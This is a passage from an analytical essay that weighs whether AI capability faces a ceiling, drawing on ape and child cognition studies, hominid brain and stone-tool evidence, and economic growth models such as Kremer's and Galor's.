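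In an interview with EFF, a digital-rights group, Narayanan gave two reasons to expect a ceiling. Doctors are limited by what medical research has discovered so far, not by how fast they think. In writing, it isn't clear what doing much better than the best people would mean, and no text can persuade a reader of just anything. The first reason is weaker, because a machine could do the missing medical research, although it would have to wait for trials on patients.

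*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that nobody can tell in advance whether a limit on human performance is one that no intelligence could pass. Human predictions of protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy when the program AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a strong reason not to infer a ceiling from a long plateau. The example applies less well to forecasting elections, because physics largely determines how a protein folds, while an election depends on events that have not happened yet.

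Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. One is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, language models have already overtaken the median member of the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute expects them to match the best human forecasters by mid-2027 if the trend continues. Matching them would not show whether people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If they are, the models' scores should level off just above the best human scores rather than keep improving at the same rate.

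The other prediction is that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The reply cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. However, people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to earlier tests of this kind, in which participants risked at most a £20 bonus.

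### How output could grow anyway

Some economists who take seriously the idea of a ceiling on intelligence still think AI could raise output enormously, for reasons that have little to do with how clever each machine is.

A company can run as many copies of an AI as it has computers for, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Amodei imagines millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Machines could also collect knowledge that nobody has written down. Much industrial skill consists of small tricks, spread across a workforce, that the workers themselves may be unable to explain. With enough cameras and sensors in a factory, an AI could find these tricks, test thousands of small changes and help weaker firms catch up. Some systems that look random may only be complicated. Linguists never found simple rules that would let a program hold a conversation,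 yet language models learned to do it from examples. If plasmas or economies have similar regularities, some of the prediction error that seems irreducible can be reduced.

In the complementarity model, a hundred copies with the same physical input still produce only 1.98, which weakens the argument from copies. Output can rise past the ceiling if the physical input grows along with the copies, since doubling both doubles output. Robots could make that possible, but Kording and Marinescu note that physical inputs improve far more slowly than AI. The price of a given AI task halves about every six months. The price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 over thirty years, and the decline is slowing. Capital in the American economy grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, and if the whole physical input grew at that rate, the ceiling would take about 21 years to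 double. The argument from factory skill is stronger here, because greater skill would get more out of the machines that firms already own.

Intelligence may also ease the bottlenecks. Amodei rejects the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add little. He expects other factors to limit AI heavily at first, but he thinks AI will later find ways around many of them. It might invent laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals, design better instruments, or help improve the clinical trial system.

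Suppose the physical input P in the simple model grows with the square root of intelligence I instead of staying fixed at 1. At I = 100, P is then 10 and output is 18.2 instead of 1.98. Output no longer has a ceiling, although marginal returns still fall. If P grows only with the tenth root of I, output at I = 100 is just 3.1, but there is still no ceiling. Kording and Marinescu's ceiling therefore holds as long as the physical input stays fixed, and how long that lasts depends on the bottleneck.

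Amodei gives reasons to think that biology would benefit early. He estimates that perhaps more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks that such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

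Amodei's evidence has other explanations. A scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money and better students, so a second becomes more likely even if they are no more skilled than their peers. Amodei also says that some discoveries came late because the scientific community did not support them, and a more intelligent inventor might have waited just as long for funding. Still, if the discovery of CRISPR needed only a connection between known facts, at least some of the most valuable work in biology was held back by a lack of thinking rather than of experiments.

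*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, goes further and questions how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks Amodei describes cannot be sped up or avoided. Nobody can prove that no workaround exists, but the claim that every bottleneck can be overcome also requires evidence, and some of Amodei's examples, such as the speed of light, cannot be overcome.

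### Steep at one level, flat at another

The complementarity model poorly fits the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have strong arms and some intelligence, and the formula puts the highest marginal return to intelligence at the bottom of the scale. Under the model, early hominids should have gained the most from their first improvements in intelligence and less and less from later ones, but technology followed nearly the opposite course.

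The most likely reason is that the model describes economies in which every unit of intelligence already does useful work. Animals that cannot follow a plan with several steps contribute nothing to building a boat, however many of them there are. The returns to ability could therefore be close to zero over one range, steep over the next and flat after that, as in Jones's table. A threshold below the human level is compatible with saturation above it, and we can infer little about *Australopithecus* from evidence of flat returns among modern scientists.

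Jones's distinction between doing tasks better and doing more kinds of tasks may also help explain the human case. If hominids mainly got better at what other apes already do, strong bottlenecks should have kept their gains small. But if they gained abilities that other apes lack entirely, the same bottlenecks would have made each new ability worth more than the last.

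## How far human minds and brains differ from those of other apes

Anatomists, archaeologists and psychologists have studied whether human ancestors gained mental abilities that other apes lack. Some conclude that a new kind of reasoning appeared, which would fit the threshold view. Others think that human minds differ only in learning faster and holding more in memory, although enough extra capacity might have large effects. Still others think that young humans and chimpanzees solve problems about equally well when working alone, and that humans come to do better because they learn from one another, as the cultural view holds.

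### A large brain built like other primates' brains

Humans have about 86 billion neurons, chimpanzees about 28 billion and gorillas about 33 billion, according to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*. The total number of neurons cannot explain human achievements by itself, because elephants have more. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. However, 97.5% of these were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the human cortex has roughly three times as many neurons as the elephant's.

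*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and weighs what a primate brain with that many neurons should weigh. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to those in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, and some other primates have a higher ratio. These findings support the first premise of the argument from chimpanzees, that human and chimpanzee brains share a layout, and they make an entirely new organ of reasoning unlikely. But cell counts don't show how the cells connect, so they don't rule out the change in algorithms that Yudkowsky considers more important than size.

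The second premise is that the brain grew gradually. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, it grew from about 350 ml in the earliest hominids on the human line to a mean of 1,499 ml in *Homo sapiens* of the late Stone Age, a fourfold increase in seven million years. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls to find out whether this growth was steady. They repeated each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible skull ages, body weights and family trees, because none of these is known exactly. They found that brains grew relative to body size within each species, and faster in later species. Brain size did not seem to jump when new species appeared.

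*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes this picture of smooth growth, citing long periods in which brains hardly grew, sometimes across the whole Old World. Both accounts could be partly right, because a trend line fitted to a few dozen skulls can miss a pause. Even with pauses, the growth took millions of years, so the premise holds well enough for the argument. The acceleration in later species fits the feedback between brains and culture that Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated, but Püschel and colleagues note that it would also fit a feedback with language or social life.

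A longer life can also make a larger brain worthwhile. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, treat the brain as an investment. An animal uses much of the energy early (a human baby spends about 65% of its resting energy on growing and running its brain in the first year) and gets more food later by using what it has learned. In their model, selection enlarges the brain until the energy needed for one more unit equals the extra energy that unit brings in over the rest of life, with each year's gain weighted by the chance of surviving to that year.

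Suppose a slightly larger brain brings in one extra unit of food every year from age 15. If 7% of the animals die each year, the extra tissue yields about 4.8 units over an average life. If only 3% die, it yields about 21, so the same tissue is worth growing even if it takes four times as much food. A more valuable brain also makes it worth spending more energy on staying alive. Kaplan and Robson prove that brain size and lifespan both increase when learning becomes more important in an animal's environment. They use this to explain why humans have much larger brains than chimpanzees and gorillas and live about twice as long.

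Brains grow in this model even though each extra unit of brain adds less than the one before. But Kaplan and Robson assumed these diminishing returns rather than measuring them, so the model is not evidence against a threshold.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and working out causes. The social tasks involved following a person's gaze, understanding gestures or copying a solution that someone had demonstrated. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount on both kinds of task.

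| Scale (percentage correct) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children scored 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans start with special skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire most of what later sets them apart from other apes. These tests of individuals are important support for the cultural view.

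The averages obscure how much the result depends on one task. The social score is the mean of three scales, and the social-learning scale consists of a single task with three trials. That task accounts for about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. When the social score is averaged over the other two scales only, the gap falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

Children and chimpanzees also differed on individual physical tasks, despite tying overall. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%), while children were better at all three tasks that required judging a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be an ability to reason on one's own, which would fit the threshold view better.

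Lucky guesses also obscure differences in the physical results. Subjects could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. In a choice between two cups, a subject who knows the answer 40% of the time and otherwise guesses will average 70%. One who knows it 20% of the time will average 60%, so a twofold difference in knowledge produces a gap of only ten points.

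*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If these tests barely distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two reason equally well about the physical world.

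Humans designed and ran the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies of the same social tasks found no significant difference between apes dealing with their own kind and apes dealing with people. The children were also shyer in the test setting than the apes.

Upbringing is harder to rule out. The apes had close contact with people in their sanctuaries and care centres, but the children had been using language for about a year and had grown up among adults who point at things and show them what to do. Dogs, bred to live with humans, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, so high scores on the social tasks evidently do not require more general intelligence than a chimpanzee has.

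The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. A tie at this age means human adults end up far ahead in physical reasoning too. Herrmann and colleagues credit culture with this later progress, but a growing brain or faster learning could also explain it. Settling the question would require raising children without any culture, which would be unethical.

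Another study, *Reading wild minds*, suggests that even social skill depends on general capacity. Seven species of non-human primates played simple competitive games against people, and the researchers inferred from each animal's choices how well it anticipated its opponent. Brain volume predicted which species did better, but social group size did not. The researchers also found a gap between great apes and humans. These results favour the view that the human advantage is general rather than purely social.

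### One general ability or several

In people, a single factor called *g* accounts for about 40% of the variation in performance on different mental tests. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, reports that several animal studies found a similar factor accounting for 30–60%. Critics point out that the result changes with the choice of tasks. A common factor can also appear because every task relies on one simple process, such as learning by association.

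Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023) compared whole species in a similar way in *The ten-million-year explosion*, using a database of field observations from more than 4,000 publications on primates. The database records how often scientists had seen each species use tools, extract hidden food, innovate, learn from others and deceive. The researchers corrected these five counts for how much attention each species had received, then averaged them into a score called G. Species with larger brains tended to score higher. They used this relationship in 68 living species to estimate G for humans and 68 extinct primates from brain volume alone. Chimpanzees come out 1.2 standard deviations above the primate average and humans 5.1.

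Nobody measured the human score behind this apparently enormous gap. That score comes from extending a line through animals with much smaller brains, so it would be the same whether human ability had risen sharply at some brain size or levelled off. The line can be far off, as it is for gorillas. A gorilla's brain is a third larger than a chimpanzee's, yet gorillas score close to the primate average and lower than the tufted capuchin, a monkey with a brain one seventh the size of a gorilla's.

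Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues also report that G rose in steps, with the largest increase after the gorilla line separated from that of chimpanzees and humans about ten million years ago. Because the fossil scores are only rescaled brain volumes, this seems to contradict the gradual growth that Püschel and colleagues found. But the model behind the steps uses one value per species, so it cannot detect growth within a species, and that growth tends to appear as a jump at the species' origin. The steps are therefore weak evidence for a threshold.

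Researchers also dispute whether G and *g* are the same thing. Judith Burkart and colleagues consider G to be *g* at the level of species. Critics suggest that individuals differ in intelligence mainly because they carry different harmful mutations, while species differ in how their brains are built. If the critics are right, evidence about the achievements of cleverer people may reveal little about the step from ape to human.

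### A new kind of reasoning or more capacity

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. Many animals can learn that two objects are the same or that one is larger. People can also compare the relations themselves, and see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. Penn and colleagues think that the human ability to reason about such higher-order relations affects nearly every area of thought, and that neither language nor culture is enough to explain it. If they are right, enlarging a chimpanzee's existing abilities would not produce a human mind, and this additional ability may be what put humans above the threshold, if there is one.

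Other researchers replied in the same journal issue. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, attributes the apparent break to the extinction of our closest relatives. If *Homo erectus* were alive, psychologists might find minds at every level in between. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether the break comes from external symbol systems rather than from the brain. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the early experiences that prepare children for it.

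Some experiments support these replies. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) report in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that chimpanzees can compare relations after learning to use tokens for "same" and "different". Children under four also need such labels, and some crows and monkeys manage simple versions of the task. A strict form of Penn and colleagues' claim therefore fails. Still, people had to give the chimpanzees their tokens, whereas humans invented their own symbols.

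Cantlon and Piantadosi think human evolution increased the mind's capacity, meaning how much information it can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They cite large gaps on tasks that need no special social skill. When the task was to pick the odd object out of three, chimpanzees took an average of 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, and six-year-old children took 96. On a task with sequences, macaques needed 400 trials and humans 30. These gaps are much wider than the threefold difference in the number of neurons between humans and chimpanzees. But six-year-olds have had years of practice at working out what an adult wants, so brains may not explain all of the difference.

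Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe how gradual growth could create a new ability. A learner has found a pattern when it can describe a sequence more briefly than by listing it. For example, it could store the nine letters of *abbabbabb* as "*abb*, three times". For a very short sequence, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner can only memorise it. In their computer model, rules begin to save space only when memory holds more than four or five items. Up to that point, each extra item of memory lets the learner remember only one more item, but a learner with more memory can discover rules that apply to sequences of any length.

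This would be a real threshold within an individual mind, and a smooth increase in capacity could carry a species across it. It is less clear that humans and chimpanzees are on opposite sides of it. In one memory test, baboons did reliably better than chance only with sequences of three or four items, while humans managed up to six. But chimpanzees that had practised for a year remembered five briefly shown numerals about as well as people did, so their memory seems to be close to the critical length. That length depends on which basic operations the model can use in its rules, and nobody knows which ones brains use.

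### Copying what an animal could not invent

Capacity may also limit how long a sequence animals can copy. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a 2012 experiment by Dean and colleagues with a three-stage puzzle box. Some chimpanzees and capuchins learned one or two stages from others, but only children aged three and four copied all three. Capuchins can evidently learn by observation, despite the earlier evidence that Boyd and Richerson cited.

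A small improvement in copying could let a group keep much longer skills. Suppose each learner watches two adults, and copies each stage of a skill from either of them with probability 0.8. As before, the skill survives only if the chance of copying all of it from one adult exceeds 0.5. Skills with three stages survive, because 0.8³ is 0.51, but skills with four die out. If the probability per stage rises to 0.9, skills with up to six stages survive, and at 0.95 the limit is 13. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of stages a lasting skill can have.

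Two experiments tested whether other species can learn something from one another that they cannot invent. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box and everything they needed to operate it. None succeeded in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a box that bumblebees had to open in two steps. No bee worked it out alone, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. About a third of the untrained bees then learned to open the box from a demonstrator, without any reward for the first step.

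If bumblebees can copy something they could not invent, this ability cannot be what set humans apart. Any cultural threshold would then have to lie in how complicated a skill a species can pass on, or how reliably it can do so. People supplied the invention in both experiments, so the results do not show that the animals could accumulate improvements by themselves.

It is hard to prove that animals could never invent a skill. In *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, chimpanzees without a demonstrator eventually discovered all but two of the methods for getting at the bait. But chimpanzees have failed at a task closer to human origins. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, researchers tried six ways of showing four chimpanzees how to make and use stone flakes, and none learned. Four captive animals are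 too few to show what the species can do, but the result suggests that even the simplest human technology may be hard for an ape to copy.

### When stone tools outgrew a single inventor

Archaeologists can look for when human ancestors began making things that nobody could have invented alone. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps in techniques for making stone tools. For comparison, they also counted the steps in toolmaking by other primates, toolmaking by inexperienced humans, and random flaking. Techniques with many more steps than these presumably depended on knowledge that earlier generations had built up. The table shows their results beside typical brain volumes from the list that Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues used.

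| Years ago | Hominids | Brain volume (cm³) | Steps in making a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | *Australopithecus*, *Homo habilis* | 450–620 | 1–6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | *Homo erectus* | about 990 | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 | *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* | 1,240–1,400 | 5–18 |

Brain volume roughly doubled between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, but the most complicated tools took only one more step to make. Brains then grew by another 25–40%, and the most complicated tools took eleven more steps. Both measures have natural units, and together they are the best evidence in the fossil record for output that stays low as brains grow and then climbs steeply. But three periods are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steadily steepening curve.

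The long delay also supports the gradualists. Selection kept enlarging the brain for more than a million years while stone tools hardly improved, so larger brains must have helped hominids survive and reproduce in some other way. Christiano's argument depends on this difference between reproductive success and technology.

Stone tools are an incomplete record of what hominids knew, because wooden tools, fibres and knowledge of plants rarely survive. Any of these might have become complex before stone tools did. The comparison with inexperienced modern toolmakers may also make early tools look easier to make than they were, since these people had modern brains and upbringings. Paige and Perreault's date is therefore better evidence that cumulative culture existed by 600,000 years ago than that it was absent before. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places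 the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago.

Hominids may have been able to pass on simple skills long before they could pass on complicated ones. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominids ever forgot how to make stone tools. Hominids may have copied well enough to keep a technique of a few steps but not a longer one, as the example with puzzle-box stages would predict. But the record would also lack long gaps if they copied poorly and often reinvented the tools.

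Brain size is an unreliable guide to technology even in later periods. *Homo floresiensis*, a small species that lived on an Indonesian island between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cm³, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Yet it made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. If toolmaking has a threshold, it cannot be a fixed brain volume. Better wiring or inherited techniques must be able to make up for a much smaller brain.

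Brains also did not have to keep growing for technology to advance. Farming, writing and rockets all came after the brain had stopped growing, and the average brain has shrunk since the late Stone Age. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analysed sequences of signs made by the first modern humans in Central Europe. Producing them seems to have required about as much information capacity as the earliest proto-cuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia roughly 35,000 years later.

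## What economic history shows: long stagnation, then growth

Economic history shows how much output can change while ability stays roughly the same. *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor, 2024) dates *Homo sapiens* to nearly 300,000 years ago and farming to nearly 12,000. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the late 18th century (IMF, 2025). Over the past two centuries, world income per person has increased fourteen-fold, or about 1.3% a year. Sustained growth has therefore occurred in less than a thousandth of our species' history.

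Incomes hardly grew before 1820. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) cites estimates that income per person in Europe did not grow between 500 and 1500, then grew by 0.1% a year until 1700 and 0.2% a year until 1820. At 0.1% a year, income takes about 700 years to double. English wages bought about as much in 1800 as in 1300, and Chinese wages bought less at the end of the 18th century than at the beginning of the first century.

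If human ancestors crossed a threshold in ability, something else must have kept incomes low for nearly all the time since. This is true even if the threshold came later. Some researchers claim, controversially, that fully modern brains are only 40,000 years old, but *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that progress was very limited for tens of thousands of years after that.

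But income per person is a poor measure of what people knew. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when people can produce more food, more of their children survive, until population growth brings living standards back to where they started. China's sophisticated farming produced high yields per acre without raising living standards, and the potato had much the same effect in Ireland. A peasant in 1700 lived little better than a herder thousands of years earlier, even though the number of people the world could feed grew about 400-fold between the first farms and the first factories.

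### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined Malthus's argument with a simple assumption about invention. Let p be the population and A the level of technology. Land is fixed, so output is

Y = Ap^α,

where α is less than 1 because each extra person on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/p, or Ap^(α−1). If population always grows until income falls to a subsistence level s, then

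p = (A/s)^(1/(1−α)).

With α at two thirds, doubling the level of technology lets the land support eight times as many people.

Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million, so a larger population gets more ideas and everyone can use them all. If g is each person's inventiveness, technology grows at the rate gp. Putting the two assumptions together,

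growth rate of population = gp/(1 − α).

A population ten times as large therefore grows ten times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years and found that the population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. The table compares some of the estimates with the values calculated from that figure.

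| Start of period | Population (millions) | Estimated growth per year | Growth at 0.52% per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004% | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0021% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

This crude model fits remarkably well until the end of the period, when richer families were having fewer children. In 1960, three electrical engineers extended a similar formula into the future and calculated, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

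Each person's inventiveness, g, is the same in every row of the last column, so the acceleration comes entirely from the number of people. Doubling both people and land doubles output straight away, and the larger population also invents faster, so output eventually more than doubles. These increasing returns to scale are not evidence about the returns to being cleverer. Goodfriend and McDermott (1994), in *Early Development*, argue that numbers also matter because a growing population lets people specialise.

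The model's population looks flat for a long time when plotted against time, then almost vertical, yet no critical population separates the two stretches. The same formula can turn a modest difference in ability into an enormous gap. If two species start with equal numbers but one is half as inventive per head, the less inventive species has only doubled by the time the formula sends the other's population to infinity. A species with a tenth of the inventiveness would have grown by 11%. Someone comparing the species at that moment might infer a threshold in ability, although the formula has none. Hanson's suggestion that humans pulled away from other apes through a faster growth rate works the same way.

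A threshold does appear if people also forget things. If a fraction δ of technology is lost each year, technology grows at the rate gp − δ, so it advances only when the population is larger than δ/g. A species just below that level could start advancing by becoming more numerous or slightly more inventive. Kremer mentions that forgetting could have this kind of effect in very small populations, but thinks it matters little for the world as a whole.

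### Regions that rising seas cut off

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several regions. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, those with more land had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

By 1500, four inhabited regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area: the Old World, the Americas (which had cities and elaborate calendars), mainland Australia, and Tasmania. If population made no difference, the chance of their technology falling in this order would have been 1 in 24. Henrich attributed Tasmania's loss of bone tools to its small population. On Flinders Island, which has only about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

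Kremer also used the model to calculate population densities, choosing the value of g/(1 − α) that gives the correct density for the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

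The model gets Australia and Tasmania about right, but predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. Matching the Old World also requires growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the figure from the long population record. At that rate, the Old World's population would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, but the world's population was actually growing by about 0.25%. The ranking of the regions is therefore better evidence for Kremer than the numbers are.

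At 1 in 24, pure luck is an unlikely explanation for the ranking, but larger regions may have differed in more than their number of inventors. Galor cites Jared Diamond's argument that biodiversity affected how early people took up farming, and a large continent probably has more plants and animals worth domesticating. Contact with other people clearly helped, whatever the reason. Britain fell behind after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC, and immigrants later brought it farming and metalworking. None of this requires people in different regions to have differed in ability.

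### Why incomes finally rose

Population size does not explain why industry began in Britain. In 1750, China had about 225 million people and India 175 million, while all of Europe had 140 million. Kremer answers that ideas travel, so his model applies to the whole connected Old World. He adds that institutions or income can make people in one country more inventive than those in another. Both points are reasonable, but they mean the model explains little about where growth took off.

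Faster invention also doesn't explain why people became richer instead of just more numerous. Kremer's fuller model limits how fast population can grow. Once technology improves faster than that limit, incomes rise, and at higher incomes people have fewer children. Galor and Weil explain this change through education. In their model, parents care about both how many children they have and how much those children will earn.

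Galor and Weil prove that, under their assumptions, parents choose no education for their children until technology changes faster than some critical rate. Suppose that a year of schooling adds 5% to the time it takes to raise a child. Parents who choose it can raise about 5% fewer children, so it is worth choosing only if it adds more than 5% to what each child can earn. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn nearly everything by watching their parents, and the year might add only 2%. When methods keep changing, the parents' habits become less useful and the ability to judge new methods more valuable, so the year might add 8%.

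Population growth can carry a society past that rate because more people produce more ideas. Educated children then invent more, which makes education more valuable to the next generation. At moderate population sizes, the model has two stable outcomes, one with slow progress and no schooling and the other with fast progress and schooling, and a society that starts without schooling stays without it. Once the population is large enough, the outcome without schooling disappears and the society moves to fast progress and schooling. Galor compares this to a kettle that heats steadily for a long time before the water boils. He wanted an explanation based on gradual change because productivity rose gradually during the Industrial Revolution, which makes a single sudden shock an unlikely cause.

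The critical quantity here is the pace of technological change, which depends first on population and later on education. Some of the history fits this account well. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 had an average of 2.3 years of schooling, while those born about a century later had 9.1. Annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the 20th century.

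Galor also thinks that people changed, as families with traits suited to new technology left more descendants. Among European settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800, the founders who had a moderate number of children and invested more in each had the most descendants after four generations. The traits Galor has in mind include patience, enterprise and a willingness to invest in children's education, so even this part of his theory doesn't depend on a rise in general intelligence.

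In *Threshold Externalities in Economic Development*, Azariadis and Drazen (1990) place the critical level in human capital, the skills and knowledge that people acquire. In their model, the returns to society increase as human capital accumulates. A trained engineer, for example, can achieve little in a country without machinists, suppliers and other engineers. Two economies with the same technology can therefore settle at different levels and stay there. The threshold would be in a society's accumulated skill, so people with identical natural ability could be on either side of it.

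Evidence for thresholds in average education is mixed. *Human Capital and Growth* (1989) reports that literacy did not help explain differences in growth between countries once the analysis included investment and other variables. But if literate workers attract investment, holding investment constant hides part of their contribution. Britain is stronger evidence against a threshold because it industrialised with little schooling. As late as 1855, only 11% of its children were enrolled in primary school. Scandinavia fell behind Britain even though everyone there could read by 1800.

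### A skilled minority

The average may be the wrong thing to measure. The economic historians Joel Mokyr and Hans-Joachim Voth credit the Industrial Revolution to "the ingenuity and technical ability of a minority". *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) tests this idea in France using a publisher's list of more than 8,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an 18th-century collection of scientific and technical knowledge. It compares subscriptions per inhabitant with later growth in almost 200 cities.

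Cities with more subscribers grew faster between 1750 and 1850. Literacy was associated with greater prosperity at any given time, but did not predict growth. Subscriptions and literacy were uncorrelated, which made it possible to separate the effect of a small educated elite from that of ordinary schooling. A survey of more than 14,000 firms in the 1840s points to a mechanism. Firms in modern, innovative industries were much more productive in regions with many subscribers, but firms in old industries were not.

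Subscribers were often rich, so wealth could explain some of the link between subscribers and growth. Squicciarini and Voigtländer therefore used noble families as a measure of local wealth, and found that they predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers. Total book sales did not predict growth. The link with subscribers held before and after the French Revolution, despite the radical change in institutions. Local culture or geography could still explain both the subscriptions and the growth, and Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not claim that the elite's knowledge was the fundamental cause of growth.

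Specialised knowledge is the critical factor in this account. Buying an encyclopedia shows an interest in science and enough money to pursue it, which is different from high general intelligence. Scientific societies and other signs of a local elite existed well before 1750, but their link with growth became stronger once there was new industrial technology to adopt. Similar people with similar interests contributed more to growth because their surroundings had changed.

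### Many changes at once

Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, thinks sustained growth required more than knowledge. *How technological progress leads to economic growth* (Chokshi) lists Mokyr's conditions for it, which include useful knowledge, people with the mechanical skill to apply it, and institutions and a society open to change.

The AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu drew a similar lesson in a 2025 interview with Patel. Besiroglu argued that calling the coming change an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase dramatically, but farming, transport, law and finance changed too, and people moved to cities. Besiroglu expects smarter machines to be one part of a similarly broad transformation. He and Erdil still predict explosive economic growth; they object only to treating intelligence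 as the sole cause.

If these changes were complements, growth could have stayed low until the last of them was in place and then risen quickly. The combination would have had a threshold even if intelligence had no critical level of its own. It is hard to tell from one Industrial Revolution which changes were indispensable. Countries that industrialized later could import British machines and methods, so they were not independent trials.

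### Weak numbers and harder ideas

Estimates of prehistoric population can differ widely because nobody counted people at the time. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source gives 7 million people and another of his sources gives 86.5 million. In the second series, population grew 16-fold in the 4,000 years before 4000 BC, then grew more slowly until AD 1 despite being larger. DeLong (1998) uses the same figures as Kremer's main source, so it adds no independent support for them.

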